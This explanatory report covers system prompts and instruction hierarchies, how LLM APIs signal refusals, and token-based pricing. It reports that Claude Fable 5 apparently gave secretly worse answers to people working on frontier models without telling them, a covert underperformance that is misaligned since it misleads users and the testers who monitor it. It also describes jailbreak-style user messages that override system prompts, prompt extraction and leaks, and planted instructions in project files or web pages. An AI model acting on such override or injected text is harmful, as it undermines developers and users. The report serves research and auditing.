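### From a paragraph to a chain of command

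Since GPT-4, developers have been able to put their instructions in a system prompt instead of mixing them with the customer's text. They can also fine-tune a model, but that takes training data and money, and they may have to do it again for the next model. Anyone who can write can edit a system prompt in minutes. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) collected 1,309 system prompts for *Who Controls the Conversation?*, and 1,107 of them came from single-purpose chatbots of a kind ordinary users can build, such as a German teacher for beginners.

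The number of roles grew as models had to handle more kinds of text. Function calling added a role for tool results. With its newer models, OpenAI later separated its own instructions from its customers' by keeping the system level for itself and having application developers write "developer" messages. People often still call the developer's text a system prompt.

OpenAI calls the resulting order a chain of command. OpenAI's rules rank highest, followed by the developer's instructions and then the user's. Text returned by tools ranks lowest, partly because strangers can hide instructions in it. The ranking matters only when instructions conflict. If the developer of the weather assistant writes "Answer only weather questions" and a user asks for a poem about love, the model should decline. If the user asks for tomorrow's forecast in one sentence, there is no conflict and the model should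 comply.

### How models learn the ranking

No software enforces this order, so the model has to learn in training what the role markers in the chat template imply. Researchers call the trained ranking an instruction hierarchy. In 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on invented conflicts between instructions so that they would follow the higher-ranked one. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system message that asks for an answer in English and a user who asks for one in French. Training rewards the English answer. After enough examples like this, the model should also favour the system message in conflicts it hasn't seen.

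Researchers have since tried other methods. One adds a learned label to each token to show whether it came from the system, the user or outside data, so the model doesn't have to rely on markers at the start of each message. Another uses a program to check which instruction the model obeyed, which makes training examples easier to produce.

Such training can also teach a model a superficial shortcut instead of a real distinction between roles. The system message normally comes first, so a model that favoured the earliest text would look as if it respected the ranking. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies have found models often learn such shortcuts.

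### When the system prompt and the user disagree

Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested eight open-weight models on 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON (a data format) and answering in plain prose. A program could check which instruction a model had followed. When a model received only one instruction from a pair, it followed it more than 94 percent of the time. When one instruction was in the system prompt and the other was in the user's message, models followed the system prompt between 10 and 96 percent of the time, depending on the model.

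To rule out the possibility that the model simply favoured the earliest text, Balp-Straffon and colleagues also put both instructions in the user's message and measured how often the model followed the first one. Subtracting that rate from the rate for the system prompt gives the effect of the system role. For example, if a model follows an instruction 60 percent of the time when it is in the system prompt and 40 percent of the time when it comes first in the user's message, the effect is +0.20.

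| Model | Effect of the system role | In a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.45 | Gives the system prompt extra weight |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 | Gives the system prompt extra weight |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +0.19 | Gives the system prompt extra weight |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.02 | Makes little distinction |
| Gemma-4-E2B | −0.03 | Makes little distinction |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 | Gives the system prompt less weight |
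| A second Llama model | −0.26 | Gives the system prompt less weight |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.29 | Gives the system prompt less weight |

A likely explanation for Gemma 3 is its chat template, which has no system role, so the software puts the system prompt into the user's message. A developer who sends this model a system prompt in the usual request format may get a normal reply, with no sign that the model never received a separate system message.

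More surprisingly, three models followed an instruction less often when it came from the system prompt than when it came first in the user's message, perhaps because they had learned to treat the user's message as the real request. The two Llama models' instructions were also the easiest to override. When the user's message imitated a jailbreak, an attempt to get a model to abandon its rules, these models followed the system prompt in at most 2 percent of cases.

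Zeng and colleagues found similar weaknesses in three models from 2024, the largest of which was Llama-3.1-70B. When instructions conflicted, these models followed the system prompt only 4 to 18 percent of the time. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system prompt raised this to between 9 and 32 percent in the version of the test that included it. Job titles had more influence. When a single user message contained contradictory demands from a CEO and an intern, the models followed the CEO 34 to 61 percent of the time. The models had apparently learned more about rank from human writing than from their role markers.

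Balp-Straffon and colleagues studied conflicts over matters such as format, wording and style, because a program can check those reliably. The study leaves open whether models behave the same way in conflicts about safety, so it doesn't show that system prompts fail to keep models safe. A model that lets a user have a numbered list instead of bullet points may still refuse to reveal another customer's records, and many developers would be happy with both decisions.

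Neither study tested the leading commercial models, which are newer and much larger. Within the Gemma 4 family, the effect of the system role rose with model size, from −0.03 to +0.45, so the leading models may well do better. But Zeng and colleagues cite evaluations from 2024 and 2025 in which commercial models also broke the hierarchy.

A model that follows the user over the system prompt may still represent the conflict between them internally. Balp-Straffon and colleagues predicted which side Llama-3.1-8B would take with 97 percent accuracy from its internal activity just before it answered. Predictions based only on the type of conflict and how each side was worded were 80 percent accurate. The researchers also altered the model's internal activity, which raised its compliance with the system prompt on four of the conflicts from 13 to 53 percent.

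Zeng and colleagues did better on their own test, reaching 70 to 92 percent. Their method estimates how much the system's and the user's instructions each contribute to the first token of the answer. In the parts of the model where the user's instruction contributes more, it strengthens the stored values for the system's instruction and weakens those for the user's. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a company using a model through an API would have to rely on the provider to apply it.

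### What companies put in system prompts

Most companies keep their system prompts secret, but people often extract them, and volunteers publish the results. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) merges four such collections into a corpus of 407 prompts, about 370 of them distinct, from 62 companies and projects. Anthropic officially published 31 of the 407. The rest are leaks or reconstructions, which may be incomplete or altered.

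Patsakis and colleagues analyzed system prompts that averaged 5,630 words for chat assistants and 3,878 for coding agents. They used a simple program to sort the text by subject and found that about 58 percent of the words concerned tools and procedures, 12 percent formatting and style, and only about 5 percent safety policy. Among rules with emphatic words such as "NEVER" or "CRITICAL", 639 were about using tools and 56 were about harmful content.

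The program chose the right category for only 35 of the 48 passages checked, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the errors probably don't explain a gap as wide as 58 to 5. A short rule can also matter more than pages of instructions about tools. Even so, system prompts seem to be mainly about how to operate the product, and people who read leaked ones to learn a company's values will mostly find instructions for searching the web and editing files.

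Companies have borrowed from each other's prompts. Half of the five-word sequences in a prompt for CodeBuddy, a coding assistant from the Chinese company Tencent, also appear in the prompt for Cline, an open-source one. The sentence that introduces the assistant is identical except for the name. More often, prompts for similar products cover the same topics in different words, which suggests that their developers share ideas about what a system prompt should contain.

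Anthropic's published prompts are the most reliable record of how a prompt changes. Across 12 dated versions of the prompts for its Sonnet models, which are around 3,000 words long, Anthropic added or removed an average of 1,319 words per update, while the net change in length averaged only 362. A series of leaked Claude prompts changed more than ten times as much between versions, but part of that may be because people extracted different portions each time.

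Long prompts are also hard to maintain. A 34,900-word prompt for Anthropic's Cowork agent contained 922 details that could go out of date, such as model names and web addresses, though many were repeats. Of the 407 prompts, 286 contained requests for both brevity and thoroughness. These requests may apply to different situations, but the model has to infer which one applies.

Patsakis and colleagues also compared five of Anthropic's published prompts with leaked prompts for the same models:

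| | Published | Leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 3,080 words | 20,215 words |
| Safety policy | 34.5% | 8.9% |
| Tools and procedures | 17.1% | 57.2% |

For four of the five models, 76 to 94 percent of the published text also appeared word for word in the leaked prompt, which is good evidence that those leaks are largely genuine. For Sonnet 4.6, the figure was only 38 percent. Most of the unpublished text is about tools. But going by these averages, a leaked prompt has about 1,800 words of safety policy and a published one has about 1,060, so Anthropic may be leaving out some safety instructions too.

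### Instruction files for coding agents

Coding agents can also take standing instructions from files, not just from API requests. Programmers keep a text file called AGENTS.md alongside a project's code. It might explain how to run the project's tests or list a folder that agents should leave alone. An agent that supports the format reads the file before starting work, so programmers don't have to repeat the instructions. OpenAI and several other makers of coding agents adopted the format in 2025, and the Agentic AI Foundation now hosts it. Anthropic introduced a similar file, CLAUDE.md, for Claude Code.

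Project instruction files are easy to move between agents because they contain ordinary text. Renaming a file takes much less work than rewriting a program for a different API. Deciding how much authority the text should have is harder. The request formats have no role for a project's instruction file, so its rank depends on whether the agent's software puts it in a system, developer or user message. A programmer can't tell which from the file. Anyone who downloads a stranger's project also downloads the stranger's instructions, and an agent may treat them as if its user had written them.

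One clear advantage of instruction files over most system prompts is that programmers usually keep them under version control, which records each change, when it happened and who made it.

### A control that is easy to change

One reason to rely on system prompts is that people can read them. Most of what shapes a model's behaviour is in billions of numbers that nobody can interpret directly, but a lawyer or a safety auditor can read an instruction and object to it. Developers can also change a system prompt quickly. When an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in 2025, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the harm, as Neumann, Pi and Singh recount.

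The case against relying on system prompts is that being able to read an instruction doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it, since only the model's training enforces it. Users usually can't see the prompt, and whoever can edit it can change the behaviour of a product with millions of users without their knowledge. Companies have reason to keep prompts secret, since attackers could study a published prompt for ways around its rules. But secrecy is hard to maintain. Many companies in Patsakis and colleagues' corpus tell their models not to reveal the prompt, and the prompts leaked anyway.

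Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, shows these strengths and weaknesses together. In May 2025, it began mentioning claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorization, bypassing its review process. The company promised tighter controls on such edits and began publishing Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub.

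In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks. This time outsiders could follow some of the fixes. Neumann and colleagues show that on 9 July, xAI deleted an instruction not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Three days later, it added a similar one. On 15 July, it removed a line permitting vulgarity and added one requiring Grok to form its own views instead of relying on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

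Publication made these edits visible, but it didn't prevent the July failure or fully explain it. xAI blamed an update to other code that had brought outdated instructions back into use for about 16 hours. Readers can't confirm that a published prompt matches the instructions the model is currently receiving, though an auditor with access to the running system could. Prompt edits take effect quickly, which let xAI repair Grok within days but also lets one careless or unauthorized edit reach every user at once.

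### What users want to see

Neumann, Pi and Singh surveyed 109 people about system prompts. Most already knew or suspected that such instructions existed. About 68 percent definitely wanted some transparency, and another 21 percent wanted it in certain situations, such as when a model gives medical or financial advice. At the same time, 73 percent accepted that publishing prompts could create security problems.

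They disagreed about how much they wanted to read. The most popular choice was the complete prompt, at 27 percent, followed by a summary, at 23 percent. Many wanted the information when they first used a product or when the company updated it. Among specific subjects, they most often picked legal and safety rules and the quality of responses, and were least interested in how the system operates.

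Anthropic's official published prompts appear to focus on behaviour and leave out most of the instructions for tools. This may suit users, but it is less useful to auditors, because tool instructions affect what an agent can do.

About 79 percent of participants also wanted some influence over the system prompt, but only 8 percent wanted to edit it freely. Most of the others preferred more limited options, such as choosing from preset versions. The sample was small, and people often show less interest in disclosure when a company offers them a long document than they express in surveys. The survey is better evidence that users object to complete secrecy than that many would read a 3,000-word document.

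### System prompts in government rules

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), the July 2025 executive order on US federal procurement, names system prompts as something vendors may disclose. It leaves the details to later guidance, which was to avoid demanding model weights where practicable.

Vought (2025) issued that guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, in December as director of the White House budget office. Agencies that buy a language model must request four things: an acceptable use policy, documentation such as a model card, resources for users and a way to give feedback. An agency that needs more assurance may request additional information, including system prompts and any that a reseller has added to another company's model. The guidance doesn't bind national security systems, and it expires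 in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for much of the government, has written a contract clause to apply the same principles. The March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), mentioned system prompts only as material that an agency might submit to a model and would own. The revised draft in June listed them, along with training data and fine-tuning, among the ways a vendor might introduce "ideological dogma", according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, reports that GSA made some changes that industry groups had requested and issued the final clause on 1 October, and that it took effect on 19 October.

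Other governments have approached system prompts differently. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann and colleagues report that a British framework from December 2025 asks public bodies to document the system prompts they use, while draft guidance from Singapore proposes testing how prompts affect what a model discloses or blocks. The European Union's voluntary code gives evaluators the system prompt but doesn't require a log of changes or a new evaluation when the prompt changes, so an evaluator's copy could be out of date within weeks.

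Neumann and colleagues call the main danger a "compliance illusion", in which a company's prompt appears to satisfy a rule and a regulator approves it, but the model behaves differently. They recommend that governments combine disclosure with tests of the model's behaviour. Companies, they say, should record why they changed a prompt and test each new version against clear thresholds before release. The tests should cover instructions from every party together, because a developer's rule that works alone may fail when the provider or a customer adds other instructions. They also advise against standard wording unless it has proved reliable across different models and uses.

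These proposals would let companies write whatever prompts they like, so they would take less work than changing the role system itself. They would also remove some of the convenience that made system prompts popular, because companies would have to test every edit and could no longer change their products in minutes. Letting companies make emergency edits first and test them soon afterwards would keep most of that convenience. GSA's June draft relied less on the text of prompts because it let the government test a vendor's model without notice, using the government's own questions.

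## How an API says no

A developer can use a system prompt to tell a model what to decline. The developer's program then needs a way to distinguish a refusal from an answer, and companies have not agreed on one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google report refusals in different fields, with different lists of reasons, and these can differ even between one company's products.

### Who declined the request

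People use the word "refusal" for three different events. The model can write a reply that declines the request. A classifier, a separate AI system that checks for misuse, can block the request or cut off the answer. Or the company may have withdrawn the customer's access to the model or never granted it. Developers need to know which happened. A clearer request might change the model's reply, and another model might answer a request that a classifier blocked, but only the company can grant or restore access.

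In OpenAI's Responses format, a refusal written by the model has its own type, `refusal`, separate from ordinary text. If a content filter intervenes, the reply is incomplete and OpenAI gives the reason as `content_filter`. Other blocks arrive as errors. OpenAI's *Cancel a response* lists `invalid_prompt` and `bio_policy` alongside technical faults such as an oversized image. A developer in the forum thread *Why are simple prompts flagged as violating policy?* got `invalid_prompt` with advice to try a different prompt, but no category of violation.

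Another OpenAI code, `cyber_policy`, normally means that the company has temporarily revoked access because of suspicious activity, according to its *Cybersecurity checks*. For organizations whose data OpenAI doesn't retain, the code can also mean that a classifier flagged a single request.

Anthropic's API returns the stop code `refusal` when a classifier intervenes. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* says that refusals the model writes itself arrive as ordinary text, but *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), published on Anthropic's site, says that both kinds carry the stop code. In Managed Agents, another Anthropic product, a refused turn can carry the code for a normal ending, so the program has to check a second field to detect the refusal.

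Google's older format returned HTTP status 200, the code for success, when it blocked a request, as a reply in the Google forum thread *FinishReason* confirmed. Its newer Interactions API returns an HTTP 400 error instead, according to Google's *Safety settings*.

| Event | What the program receives | Reasons available |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: the model declines | A reply with a `refusal` part | Free text |
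| OpenAI: a filter stops the output | An incomplete reply | `content_filter` |
| OpenAI: a block on the request or account | An error | `invalid_prompt`, `bio_policy`, `cyber_policy` and others |
| Anthropic: a classifier declines | HTTP 200 with the stop code `refusal` | Five categories, or none |
| Google, older format: a filter blocks | HTTP 200 with `blockReason` or `finishReason` | `PROHIBITED_CONTENT`, `OTHER` and others |
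| Google, newer format: a filter blocks | HTTP 400 | `safety`, `jailbreak`, `prohibited_content`, `blocklist` |

The reasons for refusal also differ between providers. Anthropic has a category for biology, while Google's adjustable filters cover harassment, hate speech, sexual content, dangerous content and jailbreaks. Google's older code `OTHER` covers everything without its own code, apparently including prompts in languages Gemini doesn't support, according to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*.

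Google's adjustable filters block content based on how likely it is to be unsafe, regardless of how severe the harm would be. Google says, for example, that "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", although the second describes a worse injury. These filters are off by default on current models, but developers can't turn off protections against core harms such as child abuse.

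### What happens when Claude Fable 5 refuses

Anthropic already had a refusal stop code in October 2025, but it had no categories. The company advised developers who got frequent refusals to switch to an older model themselves. It launched a more elaborate scheme with Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026.

If a security researcher asks Fable 5 to analyze malware and a classifier flags the request, the researcher's program receives HTTP status 200, the stop code `refusal`, an empty answer, the category `cyber` and a one-sentence explanation. If the classifier intervenes partway through an answer, the program may already have received the beginning, which Anthropic tells developers to discard.

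Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* now lists five categories, two more than the launch guide:

| Category | What the request could do | In the launch guide? | Charge if refused before any output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cyber` | Enable cyber harm, such as malware | Yes | No |
| `bio` | Enable biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods | Yes | Yes |
| `reasoning_extraction` | Make the model reproduce its internal reasoning in its answer | Yes | Yes |
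| `frontier_llm` | Help develop competing AI models | No | Yes |
| `general_harms` | Break another part of the usage policy | No | No |

Not all of these refusal categories are purely about safety. Anthropic's commercial terms restrict the work covered by `frontier_llm`, so a total count of refusals would mix safety with protection from competitors.

Anthropic's Fable 5 originally gave worse answers when it detected someone working on frontier language models, without notifying them or switching to another model, Silicon Canals reported. On 11 June, Anthropic began openly sending flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8 instead, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026). Secretly worsened answers are harder to monitor than any badly labelled refusal because developers and outside testers can't count them.

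Developers can have Anthropic rerun a refused request on another model. They can name up to three models or let Anthropic choose one based on the category of refusal. Anthropic recommends no substitute for `reasoning_extraction`, so those refusals stand by default. The reply includes the name of the model that answered and a record of each attempt. For about an hour, later messages in the same conversation usually go straight to the substitute, to avoid repeating a predictable refusal.

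OpenAI has also used rerouting. In April 2026, it sent high-risk cybersecurity requests in Codex to GPT-5.2, a less capable model, and notified the user (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*).

Anthropic initially did not charge for a refusal that came before any output. It now charges for these refusals in three categories, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and it chose those categories because it measures few false positives in them. The charge may deter someone who sends thousands of versions of a forbidden request, but a biologist whose legitimate request triggers a classifier also pays it.

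Switching models can add another cost. Anthropic lets developers cache a long conversation and reuse it at a tenth of the normal input price. But adding text to the cache costs at least 1.25 times the normal price, and the substitute model needs its own copy. Moving a cached conversation of 100,000 tokens would therefore cost at least as much as 125,000 ordinary input tokens, compared with 10,000 if the substitute had handled the conversation all along.

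A fallback credit refunds the difference, which removes a financial reason to leave a user with only a refusal. Anthropic applies the credit automatically when it reruns a request itself. Developers who write their own retry have to return a one-time code within five minutes, with exactly the same system prompt, messages and tools. According to AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)*, a code issued on Amazon's platform works only there.

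### How often the safeguards act

At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average, including some harmless ones. Heloir Yan, in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, objects that a session can be a short chat or an eight-hour job for an agent.

Suppose safeguards trigger in 5 percent of typical sessions, a typical session has 10 requests, and every request has the same independent chance of triggering a safeguard. That chance is then about 0.5 percent, and an agent that makes 500 requests has a 92 percent chance of triggering at least one safeguard. In practice, flagged requests cluster by subject, so an agent working on an accounting system might never trigger a safeguard, while one repairing security flaws might trigger them repeatedly.

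*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports higher rates from independent tests. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8 percent of the company's tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of the tasks. These rates are consistent with Anthropic's, because benchmarks contain more advanced science and security work than most people's sessions do.

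The rerouting also made Fable 5's ability hard to measure. Vals AI, another testing company, scored it at 93 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions when Opus 4.8 could answer the ones Fable 5 refused, and at 56 percent when refusals counted as failures. The higher score is closer to what a customer with rerouting gets, but neither score measures Fable 5's own ability.

Anthropic's June figure is out of date. The company reports that Fable 5.1's safeguards cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's.

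Some newer classifiers monitor the model's internal activity as well as its text. OpenAI added such classifiers to two of its GPT-5.6 models to stop unsafe answers during generation. A similar check on Opus 5 passes suspicious exchanges to a second model for judgement. The checks cover everything Opus 5 reads, including files and search results, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Text that an agent's user never wrote may therefore set off a safeguard, and someone could plant such text on a web page to disrupt agents.

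### From refusal to partial help

Companies have also changed how their models handle risky requests. Models used to judge whether a request was harmful and then either answer or refuse, which works badly for requests with both good and bad uses. A question about how a poison affects the body might come from a nurse or a poisoner, and the model may not be able to tell which from the wording.

OpenAI's alternative, introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, is based on the safety of the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI first trained the model to reason about written safety policies, then used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its answers. Unsafe content lowered the score in proportion to its severity, and helpfulness raised it, including indirect help such as a safer alternative. In the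 poison example, the model might explain symptoms and treatment but leave out how to give someone a lethal dose.

OpenAI found that GPT-5 was safer than its earlier model o3 on requests with both good and bad uses. GPT-5 was also substantially more helpful, and its mistakes were less severe. Human and automated judges consistently preferred GPT-5's approach over standard refusals. OpenAI was testing its own product, and GPT-5 differs from o3 in other ways, but the company's controlled experiments had similar results.

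Refusals can also become more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes adjusting a model's internal activity while it answers, so that it still declines unsafe requests but explains why and offers a constructive alternative.

Partial help is better for most users but harder for software to detect. No field in OpenAI's or Anthropic's formats marks an answer that deliberately leaves something out. A program would receive ordinary text with a normal ending, even if the missing part was what its user needed.

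### Different limits for different customers

A nurse could also prove who they are, and companies increasingly offer weaker safeguards to vetted customers. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, but Anthropic lifts some safeguards for approved cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. At launch, the company also planned a programme for biology researchers that would lift the biology safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones.

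OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, has had two tiers since August 2026. Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis. Red is for organizations that have permission to test systems by trying to break into them, and it includes access to specialized models. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and OpenAI requires them to verify their identity and use a physical security key. Approved customers may not pass their access on to their users.

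The Blue tier reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but the newer GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol require the Red tier. OpenAI's replies include a field showing which tier applied, which would help an auditor interpret refusal rates. Since September, OpenAI has also offered a specialized biology model, GPT-Rosalind, to approved research organizations.

Most products serve people whom neither the developer nor the model provider has vetted. OpenAI therefore recommends, but doesn't require, that developers label each request with a safety identifier, which is a stable code for the end user that doesn't reveal their name. If OpenAI detects serious misuse, it can block that user without cutting off the developer's whole organization. It can't currently unblock an individual identifier, which is harsh on anyone blocked by mistake. Developers have to stop blocked people from opening new accounts.

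Since June, developers have been able to see blocked Responses API requests sorted by identifier. OpenAI also introduced moderation scores that month for both the user's input and the model's output. These scores could help developers find risky exchanges that no safeguard blocked, but developers have to decide which scores are too high.

### When software misses a refusal

Programs can easily treat a refusal as an answer. veeceey (2026), a developer on GitHub, described a program that requested the answer to a math problem from OpenAI's API as structured data. A content filter was triggered, and the program received an apology in plain English, which it couldn't read as data. The developer proposed reporting this as a clearly named error. A program designed to accept prose might have stored the apology as its answer.

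Anthropic's sample code had a similar weakness. In October 2025, its documentation included a program for collecting long answers. The program requested more text only if a reply had reached the length limit, and it treated every other stop code as the end of the answer. If a classifier had cut off an answer partway, the program would have returned the fragment as finished text.

Errors like this are harder to notice in bulk work. When developers submit requests as a batch, Anthropic marks refused requests as "succeeded". A hospital that had a model summarize 10,000 records overnight could count 10,000 successes and discover much later that some summaries were empty.

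Rerouting avoids many of these failures because the user gets a real answer, but it also makes the safeguards easier to overlook. During the Agents' Last Exam tests, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, recorded each switch of model in a separate log event, so testers had to search the logs to find which model had done the work. Anthropic's own apps notify users of a switch, but developers have to add this notification to theirs. Anthropic advises them to log every refusal and every rerouted answer. A developer who logged only the final outcome might see almost no refusals, whether the safeguards acted on 1 percent of requests or 30 percent.

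The differing categories also prevent comparisons between companies. Suppose a regulator wanted to know how often each company declined dangerous requests about biology. Anthropic could count its `bio` refusals but might miss refusals the model wrote itself. OpenAI could count `bio_policy` errors but not partial answers. Google would have to separate biology from everything else under `safety`. Even with perfect counts, a low refusal rate could mean weak safeguards, very precise ones or mostly harmless requests.

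### The case for waiting

Providers have good reason to wait before agreeing on a common list of refusal reasons. Anthropic added two categories and changed its billing rules within six months of launching Fable 5. An industry standard based on the June scheme would have had no code for requests about building AI models, which Anthropic was then handling in secret. A shared label could also make two classifiers look comparable when they cover different things.

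Detailed reasons for a refusal also help attackers, since someone rewording a forbidden request can learn which classifier to avoid. If companies had to publish refusal counts, they might replace refusals with partial answers that nobody counts.

A smaller standard would avoid most of these problems. One field could record whether the model, a classifier or an access rule had limited the answer, and another could name the model that finally replied. Each company could still choose its own reasons and decide how much detail to give. Software would have to accept reasons it didn't recognize, and companies could test whether it did by sending dummy values, as GREASE does.

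OpenAI's format is the most likely starting point because others already copy it. For example, OpenRouter's *OpenAIResponsesRefusalContent* documents the same `refusal` type. But that type contains only a plain-language explanation, with no reason code or record of rerouting.

The refusal signal is still much less settled than the request format around it. Google could replace a success code with an error because it was introducing a new API. Anthropic could add categories without breaking well-written programs because it had told developers to rely on the stop code alone. Such changes will become harder if developers write programs that depend on individual categories, or if laws and contracts refer to them.

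## Charging by the token

Model companies charge for the text a model processes, whether or not it helps the customer, so even a refused request can cost money. OpenAI's two-million-token plan in 2020 came to $50 per million tokens. Six years later, GPT-6.1 Sol, a far more capable model, is still priced by the token, at $2 per million for input and $10 per million for output.

### From one price to many

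The most likely reason for charging by the token is cost. A model generates its output one token at a time, and Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) found in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* that the energy this takes rises roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. A fixed price per token therefore covers a company's costs whether the output is short or long. Charging by the token also suited GPT-3 because people could use it for almost any kind of text, so OpenAI had no obvious task to price.

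Some tokens cost more to process than others, though, and OpenAI has split its price accordingly. A model can read many input tokens at once but has to write output tokens in sequence, so output costs more. If several requests begin with the same text, OpenAI can keep the processed text in a cache and reuse it. OpenAI lists these prices for GPT-6.1 Sol:

| What the customer pays for | Price per million tokens |
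|---|---|
| Ordinary input | $2.00 |
| Input written to the cache for 30 minutes | $2.50 |
| Input written to the cache for 12 hours | $5.00 |
| Input read from the cache | $0.10 |
| Output | $10.00 |

The price also depends on speed. Fast mode doubles these rates and Ultrafast multiplies them by six, while Flex, which OpenAI is winding down, halves them. On several other models, customers get 30 percent off if they can wait up to two hours for an answer, and 40 percent off if they can wait up to eight.

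Very long prompts cost more per token. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol*, a prompt of more than 272,000 tokens doubles that model's input price and raises its output price by half for the whole request. At the model's promotional price of $4 per million input tokens, lengthening a prompt from 272,000 to 273,000 tokens raised the input cost from $1.09 to $2.18.

Caching matters most for agents, because their programs usually send the whole history again with every call. Suppose an agent on GPT-6.1 Sol makes 40 calls, each of which resends the same 100,000 tokens and produces 1,000 tokens of output:

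| | Without caching | With 30-minute caching |
|---|---|---|
| Input for the first call | $0.20 | $0.25 |
| Input for the other 39 calls | $7.80 | $0.39 |
| Output | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| Total | $8.40 | $1.04 |

In practice, the history would grow. If each call added its output to the next call's input, the total would be about $9.96 without caching and $1.21 with it, so caching would still cut the bill to about an eighth. Writing to the cache costs more than ordinary input, but the 30-minute cache recovers the extra cost on the second call and the 12-hour cache on the third.

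Cache prices also give developers a reason to keep the start of a request unchanged. OpenAI can reuse only a beginning that matches an earlier request, so its *Observability and usage* advises developers to keep instructions and tool definitions stable and put new details in later messages. If a developer corrected the system prompt halfway through the 40 calls, the next call's input would cost about 25 cents instead of one cent. The extra cost wouldn't stop anyone from fixing a serious fault, but it slightly reinforces the habit of putting fixed instructions first and only adding to the conversation.

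### Copilot starts counting tokens

Until 2026, the coding assistant GitHub Copilot measured use in "premium requests" instead of tokens, so a quick question and several hours of work by an agent could cost the user the same. GitHub (2026) said that it had absorbed much of the rising cost and that this was "no longer sustainable".

On 1 June 2026, GitHub replaced Copilot's premium requests with credits, which users spend on input, output and cached tokens at each model's published API rates. Subscription prices stayed the same. Copilot Pro costs $10 a month and includes $10 of credits, and Copilot Business costs $19 per user and includes $19. To ease the change, GitHub raised the allowance for existing Business customers to $30 per user from June to August. People with annual Pro plans keep the old system until their plans expire, though GitHub increased the number of premium requests that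 models use up.

At GPT-6.1 Sol's rates, a $10 allowance would cover nine of the 40-call sessions with caching, but only one without it. Users who run out of credits can no longer fall back on a cheaper model for free. GitHub confirmed on 1 June that the new billing applied to all plans, and it let companies set a budget for each user.

Microsoft has only partly moved to usage-based billing for Microsoft 365 Copilot Business, an office assistant for companies with up to 300 users. *Microsoft Enables Consumption Billing By Default For Copilot Business* (Millward, 2026) reports that new licences sold through Microsoft's partners have had usage-based billing on by default since 2 November. However, Microsoft charges nothing extra until the customer's administrator sets a spending policy. The monthly fee still covers everyday tasks such as summarizing a document.

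Microsoft charges for longer agent tasks in credits, at one cent each. A weekly status update might take up to 300 credits, or $3, and an analysis of months of data might take more than 700. The number of credits depends on the model, running time, context and actions, so credits are a broader measure than tokens.

Metering is therefore spreading to products that used to hide it, but this is weak evidence of lock-in. GitHub switched to charging by the token because its costs rise with token use, a good reason whether or not other companies charge that way, and it didn't need them to switch too. Budgeting tools and price comparisons depend on token counts, but a company can change the unit it charges by without breaking its customers' programs, though getting customers to accept the new bill is harder.

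### Subscriptions, minutes and resolved cases

A flat monthly fee makes bills predictable, but the seller loses money on heavy users and usually has to limit them. Copilot's new plans turn the fee into a prepaid allowance. OpenAI has also linked flat fees to per-token charges. Since October, eligible ChatGPT Pro and Business subscribers have been able to claim up to $500 a month in API credits.

Nicole Herskowitz, a Microsoft vice president, argued that companies that pay for each task may limit which employees can use AI. She was promoting Microsoft's flat-rate licence over its competitors' products, and Microsoft itself meters heavier tasks. But the concern is reasonable, particularly for employees who would have to justify each use to a manager.

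Voice is the clearest exception to charging by the token. OpenAI bills its GPT-Live voice service by the second, at five cents a minute during active use and two cents on standby, so customers can check the charge by timing their use. However, OpenAI charges separately for any other model or tool the service uses, so tokens are often still part of the bill. OpenAI also doesn't always count the tokens it bills for. On two older models, it bills the text from each web search as a fixed 8,000 input tokens, however much text the search returns.

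Some sellers of customer-service agents charge for each case the agent resolves. Suppose a seller charges $1 per resolved case, its agent resolves 60 of 100 cases, and each attempt uses 20 cents' worth of tokens. The seller receives $60 and pays the model company $20. The client pays nothing for the 40 failures, and the seller earns more by using fewer tokens.

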